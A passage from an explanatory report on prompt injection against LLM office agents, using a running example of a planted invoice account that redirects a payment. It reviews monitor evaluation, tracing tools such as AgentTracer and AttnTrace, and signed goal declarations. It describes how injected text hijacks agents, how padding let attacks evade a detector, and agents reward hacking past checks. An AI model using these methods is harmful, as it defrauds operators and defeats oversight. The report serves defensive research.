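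|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash, reasoning on | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.74 |

GPT-4o's score improved when the researchers averaged away the differences between runs, so those differences were mostly noise. It could somewhat identify which situations were dangerous, but could barely predict what the agent would do in a particular run. DeepSeek was no better at ranking situations, but it could often predict which run would go wrong.

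A monitor like GPT-4o can still help an operator decide which invoices to hold for human review. This requires ranking the invoices, and pooled AUC is a fair measure of how well the monitor does that. But a high pooled AUC is poor evidence that the monitor can identify the agent's decision from its reasoning.

Differences in reasoning length can inflate within-state scores. Runs that followed the injection tended to contain longer reasoning, and length alone gave a within-state AUC of 0.63. Cutting each trace at 30% of its final length still gives the monitor information about that length. Cutting every trace after the same number of tokens avoids this.

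### One run is a noisy label

Benchmarks typically run each combination of task and injection once and record whether the attack worked. The record is correct for that run but may not reflect how the agent usually behaves on the task. If an agent follows an injection 80% of the time, two runs agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and the attack fails in one run in five. When the benchmark records a failed attack, a monitor that correctly flagged the situation as dangerous is given a false positive.

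With reasoning off, two runs of the same task agreed in 90% to 99% of cases for the Qwen3, Nemotron and Llama models that Jia and colleagues tested. With reasoning on, agreement ranged from 65% to 94%. The researchers also calculated how many runs a tester needs for the majority label to have a 90% chance of matching the more likely outcome. For Qwen3-8B with reasoning on, a tester needs 3 runs in banking, 7 in the chat tasks and 11 in travel. One run was enough only in the office tasks, where attacks rarely succeeded. For Nemotron, a tester needs 17 runs in banking. Two runs of Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed only 77% of the time even with reasoning off, so a tester should measure agreement for each agent.

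Overall attack success rates were much steadier, with a standard deviation of 0.5 to 3.4 percentage points across sets of runs. A comparison can still get the direction of a small difference wrong. In the travel tasks, reasoning lowered Qwen3-8B's attack success rate by 4.6 points, but a comparison based on one run per task would have shown an increase 14% of the time. Jia and colleagues recommend labelling each starting point with the share of its runs that follow the injection.

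### Cases that only the reasoning gives away

Even with good labels, an overall detection rate can hide how well a reasoning monitor performs on the cases the operator uses it to catch. Shiromani and Richter (2026) found this in *A False Average*, a study of reward hacking, where an agent passes an automatic check without doing the intended work, for example by writing the expected answer into a file. No outsider changed the agent's goal in these cases, so the study is only indirect evidence about prompt injection.

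The dataset contained 1,095 hacks on command-line coding tasks. About 77% were evident from the agent's commands and their outputs alone. One monitor caught the remaining 23% when it could read the reasoning, and another missed them when it could see only the actions. A monitor that catches every evident hack and half of the others has an overall detection rate of 0.77 + 0.23 × 0.5, or about 89%. Few readers would guess from that figure that the monitor misses half the hacks for which the reasoning is the main clue. Its accuracy on those hacks depends on how the reasoning is written.

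The 23% figure ranged from about 10% to 44% when the researchers changed the action-only monitor or the false-alarm rate used to define the group. It also varied with the type of hack. 34% of the hacks that left work undone depended on the reasoning, compared with 9% of those that tampered with the system or its measurements.

The split for injected goals could be very different. A detector that has the supplier's entry in the register can identify a theft like the one in the invoice case from the payment call. But if a planted line persuades the agent that the auditors have already approved a doubtful invoice, the agent's own approval looks like any other. A test set made up of diverted payments would therefore overstate the performance of a detector that reads only tool calls, and wouldn't show the operator whether it can detect injections that distort the agent's judgement.

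Giving a detector the agent's reasoning can also lower its overall score. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that checks the actions of the company's coding agent before they run. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own text or the tool results. When the developers added these, the classifier did worse on a test of actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. They see the classifier as a complement to monitoring the reasoning, since each can catch cases that the other misses.

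### When attacks are rare

Suppose the office agent completes 10,000 runs, of which 10 have a corrupted goal. A detector catches 90% of the corrupted runs and raises false alarms on 1% of the others. It produces 9 true alerts and about 100 false ones, so only about one alert in twelve is real. This share is called *precision*:

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Here π is the share of runs with a corrupted goal, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. The table uses invented rates to illustrate what might happen if the operator raised the threshold.

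| Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 1% | 9 | 100 | 1 | 8% |
| Stricter | 70% | 0.1% | 7 | 10 | 3 | 41% |
| Very strict | 50% | 0.01% | 5 | 1 | 5 | 83% |

All three rows could describe one detector with one AUC. The row with the best precision isn't necessarily the best choice. If each alert takes five minutes to review, the original threshold requires about seven and a half more hours of review than the stricter one and stops two more thefts. At 2,400 euros per theft, the extra review is probably worth it, provided the reviewers still pay attention after eleven false alarms in a row.

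Anthropic's classifier shows the same trade-off in a deployed product. Its first stage, a fast filter, blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of real actions that exceeded the user's authorisation. Adding a second stage, which re-examines whatever the first one flags, cut the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4% but raised the share of unauthorised actions missed to 17%. The miss rates are much less certain than the false-alarm rates because they come from only 52 actions.

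Most published tests are very different from the operator's 10,000 runs. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets. None varied that share. The researchers then calculated how several detectors would perform if 2% of runs were attacked. A simple detector with an AUC of 0.88 would raise about 12 false alerts for every true alert.

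The researchers also tested AlignmentCheck, the monitor that compares an agent's actions with the user's objective. With an open Llama model, it reached an AUC of 0.93 on AgentDojo, but its own decision rule would give only 10% precision at a 2% attack rate. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the precision was 32% on AgentDojo and 5% on a second benchmark. They applied it to finished runs and left out the text classifier that Meta pairs with it, so these figures don't describe Meta's full system.

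The share of runs that are bad may be below even 2% in practice, and a monitor's precision depends heavily on that share. *StepShield* (2026) calculates that a monitor with 95.4% detection and 5.6% false alarms would have a precision of about 60% when 8.1% of runs are bad. If one run in a thousand were bad, the same monitor's precision would be under 2%. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) also assumes a rate of 8%, based on malicious user queries because no closer figure was available. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's internal monitor covered tens of millions of coding runs in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them caused by the company's own deliberate tests. Alerts don't measure how many runs actually went wrong, and this monitor looks for misaligned behaviour in general, but an operator planning for a rate of 8% could be wrong by orders of magnitude.

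Accuracy is useless at such rates, because a detector that never raises an alarm is right about 99.9% of the 10,000 runs. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) calls high accuracy easy to achieve on data from the public email contest described earlier, because only 0.8% of the attacks in the first phase and 0.3% in the second succeeded completely. The F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, changes with the share of attacks in the test set, so Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, instead report the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate of 10%. The office agent's operator would need a far lower false-alarm rate, since 10% would mean about 1,000 false alerts.

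### A test protocol

The operator should choose the threshold using one set of runs and measure the results on another. For the office agent, the second set might contain the following kinds of runs.

| Run | What the agent does | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary invoice | Pays the account on file | No alarm |
| Harmless invoice that warns customers about changed bank details | Pays the account on file | No alarm |
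| Invoice with a planted account | Ignores it and pays the account on file | No alarm for a hijack |
| User asks for a new account partway through | Pays the new account | No alarm |
| Invoice with a planted account | Pays the planted account | Alarm before the payment |
| Invoice with a false claim of approval | Skips the check the user asked for | Alarm before the payment |

The clean runs should resemble the attacked ones as closely as possible. *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) provides a synthetic benchmark with ordinary runs, harmless look-alikes, resisted attacks and successful ones. The look-alikes fooled the language model that screened the data. On this benchmark, the simple detector from Abbasi and colleagues' study flagged 12% of ordinary runs, 22% of resisted attacks and 39% of look-alikes. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 12% if all the clean runs were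 ordinary and 4% if they were all look-alikes. A tester should therefore report a false-alarm rate for each kind of clean run.

Resisted attacks are especially useful because they contain the same planted text as successful ones. Pramod and colleagues used both in their injection test. Monitors that judged the agent's actions reached an AUC of 0.99, while those that judged the content of the conversation fell to 0.52. The benchmark also scores timing, giving a monitor credit only if its first alarm comes between the agent's first commitment to something harmful and the completion of the attacker's goal. For injections, that window was typically two messages long.

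Invented examples are no substitute for real data. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) reports that training a detector on 419 hand-picked harmless prompts about security cut its false alarms on similar prompts from 48% to 0.1%, but hardly reduced them on prompts from outside sources. Detection rates for attacks also transfer poorly between benchmarks. *Passing the Test You Trained On* reports that the detector PIGuard caught 95% of injections in one benchmark and 2% in AgentDojo, both at a 1% false-alarm rate. At its default threshold, PIGuard also flagged a tool output that said only that a password had been updated. The operator should therefore include tool outputs from the agent's own work in the test data.

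Evaluators also need to count false alarms per task, since one can be enough to stop a run. In the same study, a detector that flagged 30% of harmless outputs would have stopped 69% of harmless tasks. Evaluators need many clean runs to show that false alarms are rare. One of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors raised no false alarms on 825 clean runs, but its true false alarm rate could still be as high as 0.4%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs without a false alarm.

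Users change their minds, and a detector that compares every action with the first request will treat this as an attack. The best test is a pair of runs that end in the same payment to the same new account. In one run, the user supplies the account number in a second message, and in the other, it comes from the invoice. A detector that gives both runs the same verdict isn't using the source of the account number. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, offer a way to produce such dialogues in bulk. They turn automatically graded tasks into conversations in which the user revises or withdraws parts of the request, while keeping the original grader. Agents' average scores fell from 0.48 to 0.38 as the conversations accumulated outdated information. In some test runs, the agent will therefore act on an instruction the user has withdrawn, and the tester should label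 these runs separately from attacks.

The test also needs cases where the agent makes changes that the user never asked for but that serve the task. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) gives the example of an agent that updates a related security library while fixing a login bug. This is refinement, whereas moving on to unrelated database queries would be drift. Cases where the user's permission only seems to cover the action are harder. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to.

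Each starting point needs at least four runs, and more where reruns often disagree. The tester can then report pooled, state-mean and within-state AUC side by side.

To score the cases that depend on the reasoning, the tester runs an action-only detector and collects every attack it misses. The tester then reports the full detector's detection rate on this group separately. The group must include attacks that both detectors miss, because keeping only those the full detector catches would make its detection rate 100% by construction.

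Finally, a test has to include attacks designed to evade the detector. Only one of the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited did so. Their own experiment shows that a fixed set of attacks can miss a serious weakness. The simple detector had learned to associate short tool outputs with attacks, and adding 1,200 characters to the planted text cut its detection rate from 77% to 3%. The researchers didn't check whether the padded text would still redirect an agent. A full test has to count only attacks that both evade the detector and redirect the agent. It should also report how many attempts the attacker needed, as the organisers of the email contest did.

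## Tracing an altered goal back to its source

Some attacks will get past every detector. The operator of the office agent might learn of the theft only weeks later, when the supplier asks why nobody has paid its invoice. An investigator then knows of one bad action, the payment, and has to find the text that caused it and anything else the agent did because of that text.

### What the log has to contain

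*AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for this kind of investigation. The tool needs the user's request, the agent's reasoning, and the tool calls with their results. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) proposes a fuller format called the Agent Execution Record, which also stores the model and prompt versions, the authority under which the agent acts, and the passages that entered its context. A list of everything the agent could have looked up would be much less useful, since a memory store may hold thousands of notes.

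For the office agent, a useful log would contain the following.

| Record | What it tells the investigator |
|---|---|
| The user's request, including later messages | Whether the user named the account on file or supplied a new one |
| Each text the agent read, with its origin | Whether the new account came from the invoice, a memory or another agent |
| The reasoning before each call | Why the agent thought the new account was the right one |
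| Tool calls, arguments and results | Where the money went |
| Memory entries the agent wrote, with their sources | Whether the invoice left a note that could mislead later runs |
| Versions of the model, prompt and permissions | How to recreate the run |

The operator can check the agent's account of its tool calls against independent logs. Vispute and Kadam place loggers between the agent and its tools, command line and files, where the agent can't alter them. After the run, a script compares these logs with the agent's record and calculates a fidelity score between 0 and 1. This would catch an agent that reports searching the Montreal region when it actually requested Ashburn. The office agent's record of its theft would probably get a perfect score, because the agent reported the payment exactly as it made it.

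### Why saved states may not explain a decision

Many agent frameworks save the agent's state after each step so that it can resume after a crash. Vispute and Kadam define the state at step k as

Sₖ = (Mₖ, Cₖ, Tₖ)

where M is the message history, C is the framework's internal values and T is the record of tool calls. They contrast this with *reasoning provenance*, which they define as

Rₖ = (Iₖ, Oₖ, Nₖ, Pₖ)

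Here, I is the agent's intent in taking the step, O is what it concluded from the result, N is how that conclusion changed its strategy, and P is the version of its plan. They argue that the saved states are not, in general, enough to rebuild R faithfully in a form that allows comparison across runs.

Their example is an agent that diagnoses database failures. In one run, it checks whether the servers are accepting connections because it plans to examine the system layer by layer. In another, it makes the same check because it noticed a code in an error message. The tool calls are identical, and the agent may never have written down its reason or may have added a justification afterwards. Similarly, the tool's output shows that one server isn't accepting connections, but not that the agent took this as the explanation for the failure and changed its plan.

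This argument applies only when the agent gave no reason, or when agents word their reasons so differently that they are hard to compare. The message history includes everything the model wrote, so if the agent states a different reason in each run, the saved states differ too. Differences in wording matter to a company analysing thousands of runs, but someone investigating a single theft can just read the text.

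The Agent Execution Record addresses missing reasons by requiring the agent to state its intent, observation and inference at every step. Vispute and Kadam acknowledge that the agent may rationalise here too. In the invoice case, the agent might write "pay the supplier at its current account" in the intent field, and the record would still contain the false premise.

The case for recording during the run is stronger for facts the agent doesn't control. Before the investigation, the operator may have changed the agent's permissions, or a memory module may have rewritten the note that misled the agent. Vispute and Kadam have tried their format on one diagnostic agent in production, but a full evaluation is still to come.

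### From the payment back to the invoice

AgentTracer starts from the suspicious action, here a payment of 2,400 euros to an unknown account. It searches the whole history for matching tool calls, newest first. For each match, it extracts the part of the log between the user's last request and that call. If it finds no attack there, it moves to the next older match. It also drops failed calls and the reasoning behind them, because a failed call can't be a completed step of an attack.

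AgentTracer must then determine which of the remaining calls belong together. Shared data doesn't reliably show this, because one planted instruction can cause several calls that have no data in common. In an example from Yao and colleagues, a user asks an agent to download a software release and upload it to GitHub. Text on the release page makes the agent register the attacker's access key, read its emails, verify the GitHub account and clear its own working memory between steps of the real task. The commands to read emails and clear memory take no arguments, so they don't refer to the key.

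AgentTracer therefore links the calls through the agent's reasoning. A language model reads the reasoning and extracts each decision in the form

r = ⟨S, A, T⟩

where S is the set of things the decision was based on, A is the intended operation, and T is the set of things the agent expected to obtain or change. AgentTracer matches each decision to a successful call, which removes any reasoning about things the agent never did. This produces a graph in which the nodes are the user's request and the objects that tools returned or changed, and the arrows are tool calls. In the invoice case, one arrow runs from the request to the invoice, for the call that opened it, and another runs from the invoice to the payment.

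AgentTracer next works out what the request authorised. Users rarely spell out every step, so Yao and colleagues built a knowledge base that covers 11 classes of operation, such as reading, updating and sending. For each class, it lists what may come first, what may follow a failure, which targets are allowed and what needs checking. For example, AgentTracer could infer from "pay this invoice to the account on file" that the agent may also find and open the invoice.

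It then checks the action, target and constraint of each call, and marks the call as misaligned if it finds any violation. If the request contains several tasks, the call only has to fit one of them. The table shows this check applied to calls from the invoice case and two variants of the attack.

| Tool call | Action | Target | Constraint | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the invoice | Satisfied | Satisfied | Not applicable | Aligned |
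| Pay 2,400 euros to the new account | Satisfied | Violated | Satisfied | Misaligned |
| Pay 2,650 euros, including a made-up late fee, to the account on file | Satisfied | Satisfied | Violated | Misaligned |
| Cancel the order | Violated | Not applicable | Not applicable | Misaligned |

Finally, AgentTracer follows the misaligned arrows backwards from the payment until it finds no earlier one. If the path starts at content from outside, AgentTracer reports that content as the source of the injection, and the log line where it entered the agent's context as the injection point. In the invoice case, the path is a single arrow leading back to the invoice. If the path starts anywhere else, AgentTracer doesn't report an injection, since the agent may simply have made a mistake.

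Because the search only runs backwards, it doesn't show what the agent did for the attacker after the payment. If there are several suspicious calls, the investigator should start from the last one.

### When the trace misleads

AgentTracer's result depends heavily on how the user worded the request. If the user refers the agent to a document, AgentTracer lets that document fill in missing details. In one of the paper's examples, "pay the bill in bill.txt", the file is allowed to supply the payee and the amount. If an attacker changed the payee in that file, the resulting payment would still fit the request, and AgentTracer would find nothing to trace. It can trace the office agent's theft because the user specified the account on file.

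The agent's reasoning can also point to the wrong source. If the office agent mistakes the planted sentence for a message from its user, as happened in the banking runs described earlier, AgentTracer might draw the arrow from the user's request instead of the invoice and find no sign of an outsider.

Correctly tracing an altered goal to outside content doesn't prove an attack. Suppose the supplier really has changed banks and printed its new account number on the invoice. An agent that pays the new account has still departed from the request, so AgentTracer would report an injection.

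### How well AgentTracer works

Yao and colleagues tested AgentTracer on logs of successful attacks from AgentDyn and InjecAgent, another prompt-injection benchmark. In each log, they marked by hand the suspicious action, the injection point and the attacker's calls. They then mixed these logs with five months of ordinary records from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, containing 1,800 requests and 9,000 tool calls. A typical attack involved about three calls, so ordinary calls outnumbered its calls by about 3,000 to 1.

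On 300 attacks from each benchmark, AgentTracer identified the exact injection point in 94.17% of cases. It recovered 90.25% of the attacker's calls on average. Its path precision, the share of reported calls that belonged to the attack, was 93.56%.

Yao and colleagues also compared AgentTracer with other methods on 100 attacks. AgentTracer found the injection point in 94% of them, compared with 76% for AgentArmor, the best of the other tracing methods, and 70% for Codex reading the logs directly. AgentArmor recovered slightly more of the attacker's calls, but almost half of the calls it reported were unrelated to the attack. The researchers had to rebuild some of the other methods from published descriptions, which may have put those methods at a disadvantage.

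On another 100 attacks, they replaced parts of AgentTracer to see how much each contributed.

| Version | Injection point found | Attacker's calls recovered | Path precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full AgentTracer | 91% | 90% | 89% |
| Calls linked in order of time, not through reasoning | 74% | 59% | 81% |
| Language model judges directly whether calls fit the request | 64% | 57% | 78% |
| Language model searches the whole history | 89% | 87% | 86% |

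Yao and colleagues take the second row as evidence that AgentTracer would work less well on agents whose reasoning isn't available. The size of the drop may be different for those agents, because linking each call to the one before it is a crude substitute for the reasoning. In the invoice case, the account number alone would connect the payment to the invoice.

Removing the structured account of what the user authorised hurt performance about as much as removing the links through reasoning. An investigator would therefore benefit from a precise record of the authorised goal, written before the run, such as a signed goal declaration. Searching the whole history was nearly as accurate as starting from the suspicious action, but it took 31% more time and 51% more tokens.

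All the tracing tests used successful attacks, so they don't show how often AgentTracer would wrongly attribute an incident to an injection. The closest evidence comes from 100 logs without injections, in which AgentTracer wrongly marked 13 of 369 legitimate arrows (3.52%) as misaligned. It also correctly marked 25 other arrows where the agent had departed from the request without any attack. An arrow marked as misaligned leads to a false report only if it lies on a path from outside content to the action under investigation, and the researchers didn't measure how often this happens.

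AgentTracer assumes that someone has already noticed a suspicious action, that the attacker hasn't changed the user's request or the log, and that the attack led to tool calls. It therefore can't trace an injection that only makes the agent give the user bad advice. It can also miss what malicious code does, because a program that the agent starts with one call can change files without adding anything to the agent's log. To trace those changes, the investigator also needs the operating system's records.

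### Scoring passages by their influence

Attribution methods approach the problem from the other end, by estimating how much each passage in the context contributed to a known bad output. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *AttnTrace*, do this with attention weights, numbers inside a model that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. The simplest way to score a passage is to average the attention that the output pays to all its tokens. But the useful signal tends to be concentrated in a few tokens, such as full stops, so AttnTrace averages only the highest values:

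e(Cₜ) = (1/K) Σ aᵢ, summed over the K tokens of passage Cₜ with the highest aᵢ

Here aᵢ is the attention from the output to token i, averaged over the whole model and every output token. K is normally 5.

If several planted passages push the model towards the same output, they share its attention, and each looks less important than it is. To correct for this, AttnTrace repeats the calculation on 30 random samples of the context, each containing 40% of the passages, and averages the scores. Each sample is likely to contain fewer of the planted passages, so those that remain stand out more.

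In one test, the researchers inserted a malicious instruction five times into each long document. Of the five passages that AttnTrace ranked highest, 99% were malicious on average. AttnTrace took about 22 seconds per case, while an earlier method, TracLLM, took 404 seconds and reached 94%. A method that removed one passage at a time and measured the effect on the output reached only 17%, probably because the remaining copies still produced the attacker's answer. An investigator who reruns the office agent with suspected sources removed should therefore try removing several at once.

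Outsiders can't read the attention weights of closed models, so Wang and colleagues gave the context and the closed model's output to a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B. After they removed the five passages it ranked highest, the success rate of attacks on GPT-5 fell from 60% to zero. In another case, AttnTrace took 36 seconds to search an 18,350-word research paper and find a hidden instruction for language models to review the paper favourably. The researchers also tried to write malicious text that attracted little attention, but AttnTrace still found it whenever the attack succeeded.

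AttnTrace doesn't need a reasoning trace, so it can be used even when the provider hides one. It can find planted facts as well as instructions. In a test with false facts designed to produce a wrong answer, 95% of the passages it selected were malicious. Finding planted facts would be useful if the invoice stated a new account number without instructing the agent to use it.

However, AttnTrace doesn't account for what the user authorised. In an honest run, it might rank the supplier's entry in the register highest, because that is where the agent should get the account number. A high score therefore shows that a passage influenced the output, not that it was malicious. AttnTrace also explains one output at a time, so it wouldn't connect the payment to other calls that the same invoice caused.

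An investigator could use AgentTracer to reconstruct the attack and AttnTrace to answer questions about a single call. For example, if the new account number appears in both the invoice and an old memory, AttnTrace might show which one the agent relied on. The answer would be less reliable for a closed model, because Llama may not weight the two passages as the agent did.

### Attacks that began in an earlier session

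In the earlier example of an email that planted a false note in March, tracing back through the June log reaches only the note. Yao and colleagues describe how to extend AgentTracer to such cases. When the path starts at a memory or another stored item, the tool searches older logs for the call that created or changed the item, builds a graph of that earlier session, and joins the two graphs at the item. In an exploratory test, it found the injection point in more than 85% of 45 cross-session attacks. Yao and colleagues consider this sample too small for a general conclusion and left the test out of their formal evaluation.

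This works only if the operator still has the March log. The EU's AI Act will require operators to keep logs only for systems that it classes as high-risk, and an agent that pays invoices isn't obviously one. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and monitor how the system operates. Except for certain biometric systems, the article doesn't list what the logs must contain, and it doesn't mention reasoning traces.

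Companies that provide high-risk systems must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, as activemind.legal's *Article 19* page sets out. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for organisations that use these systems. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change this period.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) starts them on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

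A six-month minimum would cover the time between the March email and the June payment, but it would be too short for a false note that the agent first uses in October. An operator can avoid this gap by keeping the log of the session that created a memory for as long as the agent can use that memory.

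## Signed goal declarations

A precise record of the authorised goal helps an investigator trace a theft, but if the operator writes it before the run, they can also use it to stop one. The operator records the goal before the agent reads anything an outsider could have written, signs it with a key the model never holds, and has ordinary code compare each action with it. A planted sentence can still change the agent's reasoning, but the code doesn't use that reasoning when it checks a payment.

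### A declaration for the invoice

As with logs, the holder of a private key digitally signs the declaration, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The check fails if even one character of the declaration has changed.

In the invoice case, the operator's platform would write the declaration as soon as the user makes the request, before the agent opens the mailbox. The user specified "the account on file", so a small program would look up the supplier in the register and copy the account number from there.

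| Field | Value | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration number | 0615-07 | Paying twice, because the gateway adds up all payments made under this number |
| Payee | Supplier 118 | Paying someone else |
| Account | The account on file, ending in 3007 | Paying the planted account |
| Maximum amount | 2,400 euros | Paying a made-up late fee |
| Permitted tools | Read mail, read supplier register, pay | Cancelling the order or emailing the register to a stranger |
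| Expiry | 18:00 today | Using the declaration for a later payment |

The platform writes these fields in a fixed order and format because the signature covers the exact characters. It then sends them to a signing service, which is the only holder of the private key. The agent can read the declaration to see what it may do, but without the key it can't produce a valid signature for a different one.

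The agent then opens the invoice, reads the planted sentence and calls the payment tool with the thief's account, which ends in 9142. The call first reaches a gateway, a program that every tool call has to pass through. The gateway allows a payment a at time t only if

Verify(pk, D, σ) ∧ t ≤ expiry ∧ tool(a) ∈ tools ∧ payee(a) = payee ∧ account(a) = account ∧ spent + amount(a) ≤ maximum

Here D is the declaration, σ its signature and pk the public key. "Spent" is the total already paid under this declaration, and ∧ means "and". In this case the signature is valid, the declaration hasn't expired, the agent may use the payment tool, the supplier in the call is correct and the amount is within the limit. But 9142 doesn't match 3007, so the gateway refuses the payment and logs which comparison failed.

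Comparing the account numbers stops the theft. The signature only ensures that nobody has changed the number in the declaration. If the same platform writes and checks the declaration, storing it in a database that the agent can't edit would be almost as safe. A signature is more useful when the declaration passes through other agents or when an outside company has to check it.

### Payment mandates

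Many online services already rely on signed tokens, but these don't normally record what the user wants done. *Agentic JWT* (2025) explains that services usually treat whoever holds a token as acting for the user until it expires. This assumption fails when a language model plans its own steps. The office agent would still have a valid token while paying the thief.

The "intent capsule", a term associated with OWASP's list of risks for agents, is a design pattern in which a signed package keeps the declared goal attached to the agent's run. SC Media reports that OWASP's advice also includes signed manifests, among other measures borrowed from software supply-chain security. Such manifests usually help an operator check which components an agent is built from, rather than what its user asked it to do in a particular run.

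The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, is a much more detailed design. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* calls the protocol's signed statements *mandates*. A checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant, while a payment mandate covers the money and goes to the companies that handle the payment. If the user is present, they approve the final basket and price. If they want the agent to buy something later, for example a pair of shoes once the price drops below $100, they approve an *open* mandate that lists the conditions. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it signs a *closed* mandate for that purchase with its own key. The merchant and the payment companies then check the closed mandate against the open one.

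The user gives this approval on a screen called a "trusted surface". Both the screen and the checks must run on conventional code, with no language model involved. An open mandate names the agent's public key, so a thief can't use the mandate with a different key. The documentation recommends the shortest expiry that leaves time for the task. The agent may not present another open mandate until it receives a rejection for the previous one, so that one approval can't pay for two baskets. This last rule relies on the agent to comply, so a hijacked agent might break it unless another party also keeps count.

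AP2 has the agent draft the mandate but doesn't specify how the agent should work out what the user wants. An agent that has already read a doctored invoice could put the thief's account in the draft, and the user would have to notice it on the trusted surface. The first version of AP2 is designed for payments such as credit and debit cards, with bank transfers planned for later, so it wouldn't yet cover a typical supplier invoice.

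AP2 is now at version 0.2 and has runnable sample code. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, is continuing to standardise it. UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension* builds AP2 into a wider protocol for online shopping. Once a merchant and a shopping platform have agreed to use the extension, the merchant must sign its prices and terms, and the platform must supply signed mandates to complete a purchase.

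### Limits for a whole session

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, applies signed limits to everything an agent does in a session. When the session starts, a server outside the model creates a signed envelope containing a scope

S = (R, A, D, X)

where R is the set of resources the agent may use, A the types of action it may take, D the classes of data it may handle, and X the pairs of actions it may not combine. If an agent with scope S₁ passes work to a second agent whose role allows S₂, the second agent gets

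S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

In words, it keeps only the permissions that appear in both scopes and inherits the prohibitions from each.

The envelope also contains the declared intent for the session, which includes a written objective, the permitted resources and actions, and any resources that are always off limits. The server accepts this intent only if its resources and actions already fall within the agent's scope, so the intent can narrow the agent's permissions but never widen them. For example, an office agent that can normally pay 300 suppliers might be limited to one for this session.

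This rule has an exception that affects the invoice case. The declared intent can lift X's ban on combining two actions if it explicitly authorises both. An operator might forbid the agent from making payments after reading outside content, but a user who wants an invoice paid has to authorise both the reading and the payment. A payment to the thief could then go through unless the operator had also listed the permitted account as a resource. Muruaga says that checking the arguments of individual tool calls is outside the scope of the design.

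To test these controls separately from the model's own resistance, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call into AgentDojo runs immediately after the first legitimate call. This simulates an attacker who fully controls the model. Across 609 combinations of a user task and an injection, attacks that sent out data or money succeeded 75% to 100% of the time without the defence, depending on the group of tasks, and never with it. The defence reduced the success rate of destructive attacks, such as deleting files, from 38.6% to 4.0%. It reduced the success rate of attacks that manipulated items such as calendar entries or scheduled payments from 90.5% to 12.1%.

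Of the 18 attacks that still succeeded, 14 used the same type of action as the user's own task. The other four used a combination missing from the list of forbidden pairs. The design did much worse on attacks that need only one permitted action. In InjecAgent, 60.4% of 510 such attacks got through.

The defence also interfered with legitimate work. Claude Sonnet 4.6's task completion rate fell by 13.9 percentage points when the system refused every action that needed human approval, and by 8.6 points when Muruaga simulated that approval. The checks usually took well under a millisecond. All the benchmarks were synthetic, and Muruaga presents no data from real deployments.

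*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more radical design, in which the operating system gives an agent only the functions listed in its manifest. The manifest specifies the agent's identity, inputs, output targets and tools, the web domains it may contact, and the points at which a person must confirm an action. If the manifest doesn't mention network access, the agent's environment contains no function for using the network, so a planted instruction can't make the agent use it.

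The agent submits the manifest before it starts, but the security analysis assumes that manifests come from a trusted source. Someone therefore needs to review what the agent submits. Zhao and colleagues recognise that an agent might declare "data analysis" while its code scans the network, and that no analysis of the code can rule this out in every case. They present AgenticOS as a conceptual architecture and report no implementation or tests.

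Companies are also developing controls that compare an agent's actions with a declared purpose. Databricks' *Permission Isn't Purpose* describes a policy in the company's Omnigent system that limits a session to a declared purpose and either denies actions outside it or sends them to a person for approval. In *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, Copty, Haiby and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) instead extract an agent's long-term purpose from company policy and the agent's role and configuration. They treat the user's request as untrusted because users can make mistakes or try to misuse an agent. On AgentDojo, a detector that used the resulting profile reached an AUC of 0.949, compared with 0.909 for AlignmentCheck. An operator could use such a profile to see that a travel agent shouldn't be paying invoices, but the profile wouldn't contain the correct account for a particular invoice.

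### Fixing the plan in advance

CaMeL plans an agent's tool calls from the user's request alone, fixing their order and the limits on them. According to Qu and colleagues, it also tracks where each piece of data came from and uses policies to control which data can enter which call.

For the invoice, the plan might be to open it, read the amount, get the account from the register and pay. A planted order to email the register to a stranger would have no effect, because the plan has no step for sending email. The thief's account number wouldn't reach the payment tool either, because the plan takes the account from the register. But if the user had asked the agent to pay whatever account the invoice gave, the plan would pass the thief's number to the payment tool, and only a policy on where account numbers may come from could block it.

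An agent with a fixed plan, however, can't easily adapt to what it finds. Suppose the invoice refers to a credit note in a separate email. An agent with a signed declaration could open that email and pay the lower amount, since both actions are within its limits. A plan written before anyone opened the invoice might have no step for this.

The table shows how far each design has got.

| Design | What it fixes in advance | Status |
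|---|---|---|
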